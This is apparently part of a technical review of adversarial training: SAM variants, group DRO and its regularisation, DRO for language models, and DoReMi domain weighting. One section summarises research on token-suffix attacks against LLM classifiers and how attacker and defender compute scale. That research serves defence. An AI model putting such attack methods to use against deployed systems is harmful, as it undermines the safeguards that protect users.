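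In image classifiers, the two routes contributed about equally for most of training. In language models, the confidence route dominated after the first few steps and tended to work against the other. The shortcut also appears in the final models. In a 24-million-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest curvature of the loss was 2.7 with SAM and 10.6 with AdamW, but the loss was slightly higher with SAM, at 3.71 compared with 3.69.

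Functional-SAM prevents this. It calculates how the outputs depend on the parameters at the perturbed weights, but calculates the output errors at the original weights. Preconditioning scales the adversarial perturbation with the same statistics that AdamW uses to scale its updates. Together they outperform AdamW at every model size tested, but still need two gradient computations per step.

The inner maximisation may not improve the loss enough to justify the extra compute. At 118 million parameters it lowered the loss by 0.03, whereas training with AdamW on about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about 11 lowered the loss by 0.16, from 3.28 to 3.12. Some other settings also changed between these runs, but longer ordinary training looks like the better use of the compute.

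SAM may be more useful for what happens after pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained with SAM had a similar or slightly higher loss but retained more of their earlier ability when fine-tuned. Using SAM only in the last tenth of training, as the learning rate fell, kept much of this benefit and needed about 10% more compute.

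The researchers then used SAM to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion. The model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for ordinary training. However, its score fell 31% less than the ordinarily trained model's after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, and 40% less after its weights were compressed to 4 bits. The benefit did not extend to fine-tuning on a music dataset. Doubling the compute for 50 billion tokens adds only about 1% to the model's total training compute. But in experiments on a 60-million-parameter model, a higher learning rate also reduced forgetting, without an adversary or any extra gradients.

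Newer versions are designed to avoid the second gradient by using the running average of past gradients that the Muon optimiser already keeps. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) constructs the perturbation from this average and the previous step's gradient, so T training steps need T + 1 gradients instead of 2T. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) uses the average to choose the perturbation and also needs only one gradient per step.

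The adversary in these methods responds to earlier versions of the model. Geetika and colleagues note that its perturbation can line up with the model's last update and may then reinforce that update instead of opposing it. One of their variants removes the overlap. They also prove that their main method converges to near a flat point of the loss, but the proof holds for any direction of perturbation, so it doesn't show that the lower-compute adversary finds anything close to the worst case.

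### How much robustness does the compute buy?

Howe and colleagues measured how robustness grows with the compute spent on adversarial training. They built classifiers for tasks such as spam detection from Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion). In each round, they attacked 200 examples by searching for ten tokens to add to the end of each, put the results in a pool, and trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. The search grew from 8 steps to 64 over the run.

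Each search step computes one gradient and tests 128 candidates. By the count above, the search in a round takes roughly 70 to 550 times as much compute as the training, unless the code stores and reuses results for the unchanged part of the prompt.

The total compute is still small compared with pretraining. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of Pythia's pretraining compute for adversarial training, equivalent to ordinary training on 3 million of Pythia's 300 billion tokens. This cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to under 10%. Further rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved.

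Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total. Size alone was not a reliable defence. Before adversarial training, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack on the spam task than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

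At any fixed model size, extra compute helped attackers more than defenders. When the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could keep its success rate at 2% by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models could take more compute to attack than to defend, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

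More compute also didn't make up for leaving a kind of attack out of training. No model reliably resisted the same search when the attack tokens were at the start of the prompt instead of the end. Howe and colleagues expect that attacks on a model's internal representations, which need less compute, could shift the balance towards defenders, but they did not test them.

### Where cost is a real obstacle

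The table compares each method with the same training without the adversary. The group DRO figure is measured running time, and the others are estimated by counting operations.

| Adversary | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Group weights | under 1.05 times |
| SAM in the last tenth of training | 1.1 times |
| Co-trained discriminator, against a frozen reward model | 1.6 to 2 times |
| One embedding attack step | 1.7 times, or 2 with the original weights frozen |
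| SAM throughout training | 2 times |
| Ten embedding attack steps | 7.7 times, or 11 with the original weights frozen |
| R2D2's token search, for each new attack | about 860 times |

The extra compute is a serious obstacle to using SAM or embedding attacks throughout pretraining. Even a 1.7-fold increase is hard to justify when the same compute could train a larger model or cover more text. A discriminator would be even harder to use, because the model would have to generate text for it to score, which ordinary pretraining doesn't require.

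In fine-tuning, the same multiples apply to a much smaller amount of compute. A ten-step embedding attack is practical when the whole run takes less than an hour. Token search is a burden for a small research group, but less so for a company that pretrains its own models. Even if R2D2 took the full 36 days on one GPU, it would use under 2% of the 60,000 GPU-hours in the Pythia example. The compute required could still become prohibitive if training had to cover many more kinds of attack.

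Compute is hardly an obstacle at any stage when the adversary only reweights groups of data, as in group DRO. If group DRO is unsuitable for large language models, it must be for another reason.

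## Why does group DRO need heavy regularisation?

Group DRO needs regularisation because the adversary's group weights matter only while some groups have a higher training loss than others, and a large network can bring every group's loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on two image tasks and one language task. The runs that did badly had converged, so their result is not a report of unstable training.

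### The algorithm

The adversary in group DRO sets the weights q_g on the group losses L_g(θ). A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term, so the objective comes down to minimising the largest group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

The algorithm shifts the weights towards the worst group gradually. At each step it picks a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, draws an example from it and computes the loss ℓ. It then makes two updates:

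q_g ← q_g exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale all the weights to sum to one
θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ

Here η_q and η_θ are the step sizes for the weights and the model. Suppose two groups, A and B, start with equal weights, and η_q is 0.1. For simplicity, each update uses both groups' losses.

| Update | Loss on A | Loss on B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
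| 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

After the first update, the model takes a step along 0.45 times A's gradient plus 0.55 times B's, which lowers B's loss but is somewhat worse for A. The logarithm of the ratio of B's weight to A's always equals η_q times the sum of the past gaps between their losses, which after three updates is 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.45. If the two losses then became equal, B would keep its weight of 0.61 until A's loss rose above B's. Group DRO can therefore overshoot, like the other adversaries that carry state over between steps, but its weights stay between 0 and 1.

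For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the average iterate (the mean of the parameters over all T steps) approaches the best possible value. Their bound on the remaining error is roughly proportional to m/√T for m groups, so with twice as many groups, it takes about four times as many steps to reach the same bound. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof only loosely supports using the algorithm on them.

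### Image and language classifiers trained to convergence

Each of the three datasets contains a shortcut that works for most examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities to be classified by hair colour, and only 1,387 show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, to be classified by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

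Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They trained to convergence, which took 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. They then tried two forms of strong regularisation. The first was a larger weight penalty on ResNet50, raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, after one pass for the image models and three for BERT. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

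| Dataset and training | Average loss, training data | Group DRO, training data | Average loss, test data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, to convergence | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
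| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, to convergence | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone did not help the worst group. With average-loss training, it made the image models much worse on that group, because a model that can't fit every example stops fitting the rare ones first. Group DRO instead improves accuracy on the worst group and lowers average accuracy by a fairly small amount. With early stopping, its average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than with average-loss training.

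The strong penalty also made optimisation harder. The highest learning rates that kept training stable were 100 times lower on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA than the rates used with the usual penalty. For BERT, penalties from 0.01 to 10 either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged.

Fine-tuning BERT for three passes worked, but calling this "heavy regularisation" is misleading because BERT's designers recommend that length. The 20-pass run was the unusual choice. The term fits the image models better, since people commonly train those to convergence.

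### Why a perfect fit defeats the adversary

If a model's loss is zero on every training example, its average loss and its worst-group loss are both zero, whatever group weights the adversary chooses. The model therefore minimises both the average and the group DRO objectives. The gradients are also zero, so neither the model nor the group weights change any further. Any remaining failure on new examples is due to poor generalisation rather than a failure to converge.

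The model generalises badly on rare groups because it can memorise their training examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one reliable feature, one shortcut and 1,200 noise features. When trained on average loss, the classifier used the shortcut for the common examples and identified the exceptions by their noise. It could then classify the exceptions in the training data correctly, but the noise didn't help it classify new ones.

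This argument is incomplete because many different models fit the training data perfectly, and group DRO might still lead to a better one than average-loss training does. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) rules this out for some models. In a linear model with squared loss, each example moves the parameters along its own input vector, and its weight changes only the size of the move. The parameters therefore stay within the set of points reachable by combining those vectors, however the weights vary. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in that set fits all the data, so training that reaches a perfect fit ends at that point whatever the weights.

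A test of this result used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a 784-parameter linear model. Average-loss training, training with fixed example weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters. The proof also extends to very wide neural networks with squared loss, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value.

A bound on the effect of regularisation explains why it has to be heavy. If a regularised model's training loss still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised average-loss training by at most order √ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore shrinks the possible difference about tenfold. A penalty that barely affects the training fit can't achieve much, because the group weights have a lasting influence only when the fit is visibly worse.

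These theorems cover linear models and extremely wide networks after very long training, and practical networks don't follow them exactly. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy at convergence, against 60.0% for average-loss training, even though both fitted the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than average-loss training in this setting, which is true of their other two datasets but not of Waterbirds.

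Even a regularised model overfits small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 examples, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. But the adjustment can't replace regularisation, because the added constants have no gradient and so wouldn't change a model that already fits every training example.

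### Unstable weights and outliers

Sagawa and colleagues also found instability unrelated to zero training loss, in an earlier algorithm that Oren and colleagues had used to train a language model. That algorithm puts all the weight on the worst group at each step. In the example above, B would get all the weight until its loss fell below A's, and then all the weight would jump to A. Updating the weights gradually avoids this jump, so the fault was in the optimiser rather than the objective.

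Outliers cause another kind of erratic training. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies versions of DRO that use no groups and put weight on individual examples with high losses. One of these, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the mean loss on the worst fraction α of the data. If 1% of the examples are mislabelled and α is 0.1, those examples can get up to 10% of the weight.

They first trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 criminal records for predicting reoffending. The DRO losses fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working, but test accuracy jumped up and down. DRO became stable after they removed the 1,000 examples that average-loss models fitted worst. Removing the hardest examples might have improved any method's results, but flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made DRO unstable again and barely affected average-loss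 training.

The proposed remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch before applying DRO to the rest. On CelebA, CVaR's average test accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points between passes, compared with 0.7 for average-loss training. DORO cut this to 4.0 and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%. DORO was also tested with BERT on CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for average-loss training, 63.9% for CVaR and 68.0% for CVaR with DORO, but the confidence intervals overlap.

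Group DRO should be less vulnerable to bad data because it averages the losses within each group first. One mislabelled example with a loss of 10 raises the mean loss by only 0.007 in a group of 1,387, but by 0.18 in a group of 56. Averaging gives no protection when an entire group consists of bad data. Zhai and colleagues leave a group version of DORO to future work.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) still calls outliers a critical barrier to wider use of DRO. It also argues that methods like DORO may amplify outliers, since the underlying objective favours extreme examples. The paper's own algorithm has guarantees only for linear-type models with convex losses.

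### Does group DRO beat simple balancing?

If the problem is that some groups are rare, a simpler remedy is to balance them before training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. One samples each group equally often. The other discards data until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 9,126 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, less than 5% of each dataset. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each. The last column shows how far the average fell when they considered only models trained with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping.

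| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Equal-sized groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

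Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%. Average-loss training also does far better here than in the earlier experiments, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. Part of group DRO's benefit may therefore come from tuning for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data but no adversary.

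In the last column, equal sampling lost slightly more than group DRO did, even though it has no adversary and solves no min-max problem. The dependence on regularisation therefore evidently comes from reweighting examples that the model can memorise, and the maximisation adds little or nothing to it. Discarding data, by contrast, removes examples instead of changing their weights, so a different model fits the remaining data perfectly. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for a simple linear classifier, that discarding data to balance groups can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

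MultiNLI is an exception. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same pattern there, with 77.7% for group DRO, 64.8% for equal sampling and 66.4% for average-loss training. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut is useful in a small part of the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut because it discards or neglects much useful text, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight only as far as its loss requires. Fixed weights could in principle match group DRO if someone knew the right ones, but such weights are guaranteed to exist only when the losses are convex.

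This advantage is probably not common. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on practical tasks in which DRO and similar methods mostly failed to beat average-loss training, even with early stopping.

### Replacing the group weights with a neural network

Group DRO needs predefined groups, but a neural adversary could find them instead. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) used a small language model as the adversary. It starts by imitating the training data, then shifts probability towards examples the classifier does badly on.

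Here the training itself was unstable. In a toy test, a linear classifier had to separate 10,000 points from two domains, one 50 times as common as the other. It could not fit both domains, so it could not reach zero training loss. The adversary had two parameters, the coordinates of the centre of a cloud of points. Without a limit on the adversary, training diverged every time, and accuracy ended at about 50% on both domains, no better than guessing. Limiting the KL divergence from the original data raised worst-domain accuracy to 58.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points. An adversary with two unbounded parameters was evidently harder to train against than a set of group weights confined between 0 and 1.

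Michel and colleagues made several changes to steady the game:

- The classifier trains only on real examples. The adversary supplies their weights, as the ratio of its current probability for each example to its original one.
- A fixed KL penalty replaces the hard limit on how far the adversary can move.
- The adversary no longer maximises the classifier's loss directly, which gave very noisy gradients. It learns to imitate the training data with each example weighted by exp(ℓ/τ), so high-loss examples count for more. The constant τ controls how much more.
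- The final classifier is the saved version that does best against the worst of all the saved adversaries.

With the new adversary objective, worst-domain accuracy in the toy test rose to 64.3% and its standard deviation fell to 1.3 points. The stopping rule mattered just as much on a sentiment task in which 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones began with the word "so". Choosing the model with the best average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of zero on the validation data, compared with 32% for the stopping rule and 51% for choosing with knowledge of the groups.

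*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) later used a simpler design. Its adversary is an ordinary classifier-like network that gives each example a score f, and the example's weight is exp(f) divided by the sum of exp(f) over the batch. A KL penalty discourages uneven weights, and the adversary and the model update at the same time. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with standard deviations over five runs. The toxicity task uses BERT, and the sentiment task uses a smaller model.

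| Method | Biased sentiment task | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 2.2% ± 1.0 | 19.6% ± 7.0 |
| Language model as adversary (2021) | 35.0% ± 9.4 | 30.3% ± 10.1 |
| Scoring network as adversary (2022) | 50.7% ± 7.3 | 53.5% ± 1.7 |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 67.7% ± 3.0 | 55.2% ± 4.0 |

Michel and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell when the adversary took more steps for each step of the classifier, especially with larger adversaries. This contradicts the usual advice to solve the inner problem well. It probably happens because an adversary that reaches the true maximum puts its weight on individual examples with high loss, including mislabelled ones, while a network that is still learning picks up broader patterns first. When they gave each training example a 10% chance of getting a random label, DRO with exact example weights lost about 20 points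 of average accuracy, and DRO with a neural adversary lost about 5.

The scoring network still takes extra compute to train, and on CelebA it reached only 55.8%, compared with 89.2% for group DRO with the true groups. When the groups are known, a neural adversary brings back the instability of training an opponent for little apparent gain. Group DRO may also work with approximate groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training.

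### Pretraining on text that the model sees once

The zero-loss argument mostly does not apply to language model pretraining. Nobody can predict every next word, so the loss on new text stays well above zero however good the model is. A model that sees each text once computes its loss on that text before learning from it, so the training loss is a fair measure of performance on unseen text. The worst group in training is then also the worst group at test time, and a model of limited size has to trade lower loss on one group for higher loss on another. Early stopping and a strong weight penalty create these conditions artificially in a classifier. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such trade-offs "arise naturally" in generative models, and contrast these models with the classifiers they studied.

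Repetition could bring the problem back for small sources of text. An algorithm that draws four groups equally often would take 75 billion tokens from each in a run of 300 billion. If one group had only 3 billion tokens, the model would see each of them 25 times. If the model began to memorise that text, its training loss on the group would fall and the adversary would lower the group's weight, even if the model still did badly on new text of that kind. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many passes carries the same risk.

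Direct evidence for large models is limited, because the experiments above use classifiers no bigger than BERT. More recently, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, use DRO to reduce social bias while models learn to predict hidden words, a task closer to pretraining. They describe the results as highly stable across models, but they too only fine-tune BERT-type models.

In pretraining, some kinds of text are also inherently harder to predict than others, so the groups' losses never become equal as they do when a classifier reaches zero training loss. If B's loss stayed one unit above A's in the two-group example, B's weight would pass 99% within 50 updates and keep rising. The algorithm would be working correctly, since the objective depends only on the worst group's loss, but the model would learn almost nothing more from A.

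## What happens when group DRO is used in language model pretraining?

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tried to stop common text from crowding out rare text. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word and lower is better. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43. They also found that an adversary guided by raw losses concentrates on the hardest text.

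### From sentences to topics

Oren and colleagues started from CVaR, which trains on the fraction α of the data with the highest loss. When they applied it to single sentences with α = 0.2, perplexity rose above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. The highest-loss fifth of a corpus can be mostly garbled sentences. To reduce its loss on them, the model has to give garbled text more probability, which leaves less for ordinary sentences.

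They therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics, using a standard method for grouping words that tend to occur together. The adversary could shift weight between topics but not between sentences in the same topic, so it could no longer single out garbled text.

Using topics alone was not enough, because news is inherently harder to predict than reviews. Suppose the model's loss is 5.0 on news and 4.0 on reviews, while the best possible model would get 4.9 and 3.5. Given raw losses, the adversary puts the weight on news, although the model has far more to gain on reviews. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss, so that the adversary compared 0.1 for news with 0.5 for reviews. Nobody knows the best possible loss, so they estimated it with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. This estimate can be too high, as long as the error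 is about the same for every topic.

The resulting method, topic CVaR, was hard to optimise. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the text, with average baselined losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a topic's share by at most five, so it assigns 50% of the weight to the first topic, 50% to the second and none to the third. If the third topic's loss then rises just above 0.4, half of the total weight suddenly moves from the second topic to the third.

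Oren and colleagues found training unstable at small α, so they never set α below 0.2, kept every topic's weight at a tenth or more of its natural share, and made recent losses count more than old ones. Training then converged reliably. When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When all the training text was reviews, using topic CVaR with α = 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

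In 2021 Chunting Zhou and colleagues applied DRO to multilingual translation, where the groups are language pairs and some pairs have far more text than others. To make the objective practical on large corpora, they used iterated best response. The adversary picks the allowed mixture with the highest loss, the model trains for a while on text sampled from that mixture, and the two steps repeat. Alternating best responses can oscillate indefinitely, as Balcan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, but limiting how far the mixture can move makes large swings less likely.

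### How DoReMi works

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to find good domain weights, the shares of a pretraining mixture that come from sources such as web text, code and books. They discarded the robust model that group DRO produced. Their main dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains.

DoReMi first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on the Pile's default mixture. It then trains a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss, the gap between the proxy's loss and the reference's:

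min over θ of max over q of Σ qᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(reference)]

Here ℓᵢ is the average loss per token on domain i, and qᵢ is the domain's weight. The reference model serves the same purpose as Oren and colleagues' baseline, but it is a full language model instead of a bigram model. DoReMi then averages the weights over all the proxy's training steps, and the main model trains normally on data mixed in those proportions.

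At each step, the proxy processes a batch drawn equally from all 22 domains. The adversary then updates the domain weights with the usual group DRO rule, using each domain's excess loss in that batch and a step size of 1. Xie and colleagues made two adjustments to this rule.

The method replaces negative excess losses with zero, token by token, because its optimiser needs losses that are never negative. This clipping changes what the adversary maximises. If the proxy is worse than the reference by 0.5 on one token and better by 0.5 on the next, the average excess loss is zero before clipping and 0.25 after. The adversary can therefore give more weight to a domain where the proxy is no worse than the reference on average, because the two models differ on individual tokens.

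The other is smoothing, which mixes 0.1% of a uniform distribution into the weights at every step, so that no domain's weight falls below about 0.0045%. Without this floor, if a domain's excess loss stayed 0.1 below another's for 1,000 steps, its weight would shrink by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ relative to the other's. If the gap then reversed, the weight would take another 1,000 steps to recover, compared with about 100 with the floor.

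Averaging the domain weights matters more for stability. In the xy game with alternating steps, the players circle the solution forever, but their average position over a full circle is close to it. DoReMi's averaged weights can likewise be useful even if the weights never converge. The main model never trains against the adversary, so problems in the game can't destabilise its training run.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with domain weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy averaged 26.6% on five language tasks, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's accuracy after 75,000 of the 200,000 training steps. Its log-perplexity (the average loss per token) on the worst domain was 1.46, compared with 1.71 for the default model.

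Log-perplexity improved on all 22 domains, although DoReMi had reduced the weights of 13 of them. ArXiv's share, for example, fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that what it learns from the domains in between carries over to the others. They support this with a small simulated example. Oddly, the default model's losses ranged only from 1.58 to 1.71 across domains as different as court opinions, emails and computer code.

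Excess loss was essential to DoReMi. Xie and colleagues also ran the procedure on the proxy's raw loss, which put more weight on the hardest text, and trained a 280-million-parameter model on the resulting mixture. That model did worse on its worst domain than one trained on the default mixture, with a log-perplexity of 2.66 compared with 2.39. With DoReMi, the figure was 2.19.

### The proxies that lost on every domain

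DoReMi's widely quoted success with the 8-billion-parameter model provides little evidence about whether group DRO can train a good language model. Xie and colleagues tested that separately by comparing proxy models with ordinary models of the same size. The table gives log-perplexity on the worst domain, and the last column counts the domains on which the proxy beat the model trained on the default mixture.

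| Parameters | Default mixture | Group DRO proxy | DoReMi mixture | Proxy's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 | 19 of 22 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 0 of 22 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 | 0 of 22 |

Group DRO is designed to improve only a model's performance on its worst domain. The smallest proxy model did better on this measure than an ordinary model, but the other three were worse than ordinary models on every domain. Those three runs finished, and nothing in the results suggests that they diverged.

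Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well at larger scale. They also blame a difference in how the main model and the proxy use the domain weights. The main model resamples, training on more text from domains with high weights, while the proxy trains on equal amounts from every domain and multiplies the losses by the weights. With the 280-million-parameter proxy's average weights, 310 of the 512 sequences in a main model's batch come from Pile-CC, a large collection of web pages, compared with about 23 in the proxy's own batches.

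The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every proxy differs from its main model in both respects: the proxy's weights change at every step, and they are applied to the losses. Two more runs at each size would help. One would apply fixed DoReMi weights to the losses, and the other would resample the data using weights that the adversary keeps changing. Xie and colleagues report neither run, but they suggest that a resampling version of group DRO might improve larger proxies.

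The table shows that more than one thing changed with model size. Between 280 and 510 million parameters, the proxy's deficit against the model trained on the DoReMi mixture shrank from 0.14 to 0.09, but the proxy fell behind the default model because the mixture's benefit on the worst domain dropped from 0.20 to zero. Beyond 510 million parameters, the proxy's deficit against the DoReMi-trained model grew again, reaching 0.19 at 1 billion. A failing optimiser could cause both the lost benefit and the growing deficit, since it would find worse domain weights and train a worse model. An unlucky run could also cause both, and the paper reports only one result per size.

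Reweighting also makes the gradient noisier, because a few heavily weighted sequences dominate each batch. By a standard formula for effective sample size, applied to the average weights, a batch of 512 sequences is equivalent to about 60 equally weighted ones for the 280-million-parameter proxy and about 140 for the 1-billion-parameter one. The smaller proxy did well despite having noisier gradients by this measure, so noise from uneven weights is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the two.

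Equal sampling has another side effect that could grow with model size. Enron Emails, the second-smallest domain in the default mixture, makes up 0.3% of that mixture but 4.5% of the proxy's training data, about 15 times as much. The proxy must therefore train on the same emails many times, and larger models memorise repeated text more easily. No experiment has tested this possibility, and it would not explain why the proxies also did worse than the default models on the largest domains, though they trained on less data from those.

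*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, July 2026) provides better evidence on resampling. It compared four ways of applying changing domain weights during training. Sampling each batch in proportion to the weights gave a clearly lower validation loss than multiplying the losses by them, which supports Xie and colleagues' second suspicion. But its method has no worst-case adversary, and the comparison doesn't show whether reweighting does more harm to larger models.

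Sheared LLaMA, a 2023 project led by Mengzhou Xia, had already used resampling with a rule much like DoReMi's. It cut Llama 2 down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and then continued pretraining. Different domains recovered at different speeds, so its "dynamic batch loading" compared the loss on each domain with a target and drew more text from the domains that were furthest behind. The changing weights were used to train the final model rather than a proxy. However, that model was already capable when the continued training began, so this is a gentler test than training from scratch.

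### Weights that change with the proxy

If DoReMi were finding a property of the data, proxies of different sizes should agree on it. The 280-million and 1-billion-parameter proxies did not.

| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
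| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The two sets of weights differ more than Xie and colleagues suggest when they describe them as similar except for which web domain comes first. The two web domains together make up 71% of one mixture and 45% of the other, and the share of PubMed Abstracts differs by a factor of 13. Turning one mixture into the other would mean moving 57% of the data between the 22 domains.

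*REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites this disagreement as a sign of instability, but with different figures. It gives Pile-CC's weight as 0.67 for the smaller proxy and below 0.20 for the larger one, whereas DoReMi's tables have 0.6057 and 0.1199. Liu and colleagues probably took their numbers from a plot of the weights during training. The tables give averages over the whole run, which are the weights DoReMi uses. The correction doesn't weaken their point, because the two proxies' weights in the tables differ by a factor of about five.

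Xie and colleagues suggest that the game may have several local solutions. The averages also depend on the length of the run. Some domains started with very high weights that fell within the first 50,000 steps, a quarter of the total, so a shorter run would give those domains a larger share. An unstable optimiser or chance could also produce the same disagreement. Repeating the 280-million-parameter run with a different random seed would be a simple check, but Xie and colleagues don't report doing this.

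The disagreement affected the final model's score. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.4% with the larger proxy's weights and 26.6% with the smaller proxy's, compared with 20.0% for the default mixture. Proxies with 70 and 150 million parameters led to 21.1% and 22.5%. All four mixtures gave better log-perplexity than the default on every domain, so it seems that many different mixtures improve on it. Xie and colleagues recommend the 280-million-parameter proxy partly because it takes little compute to train.

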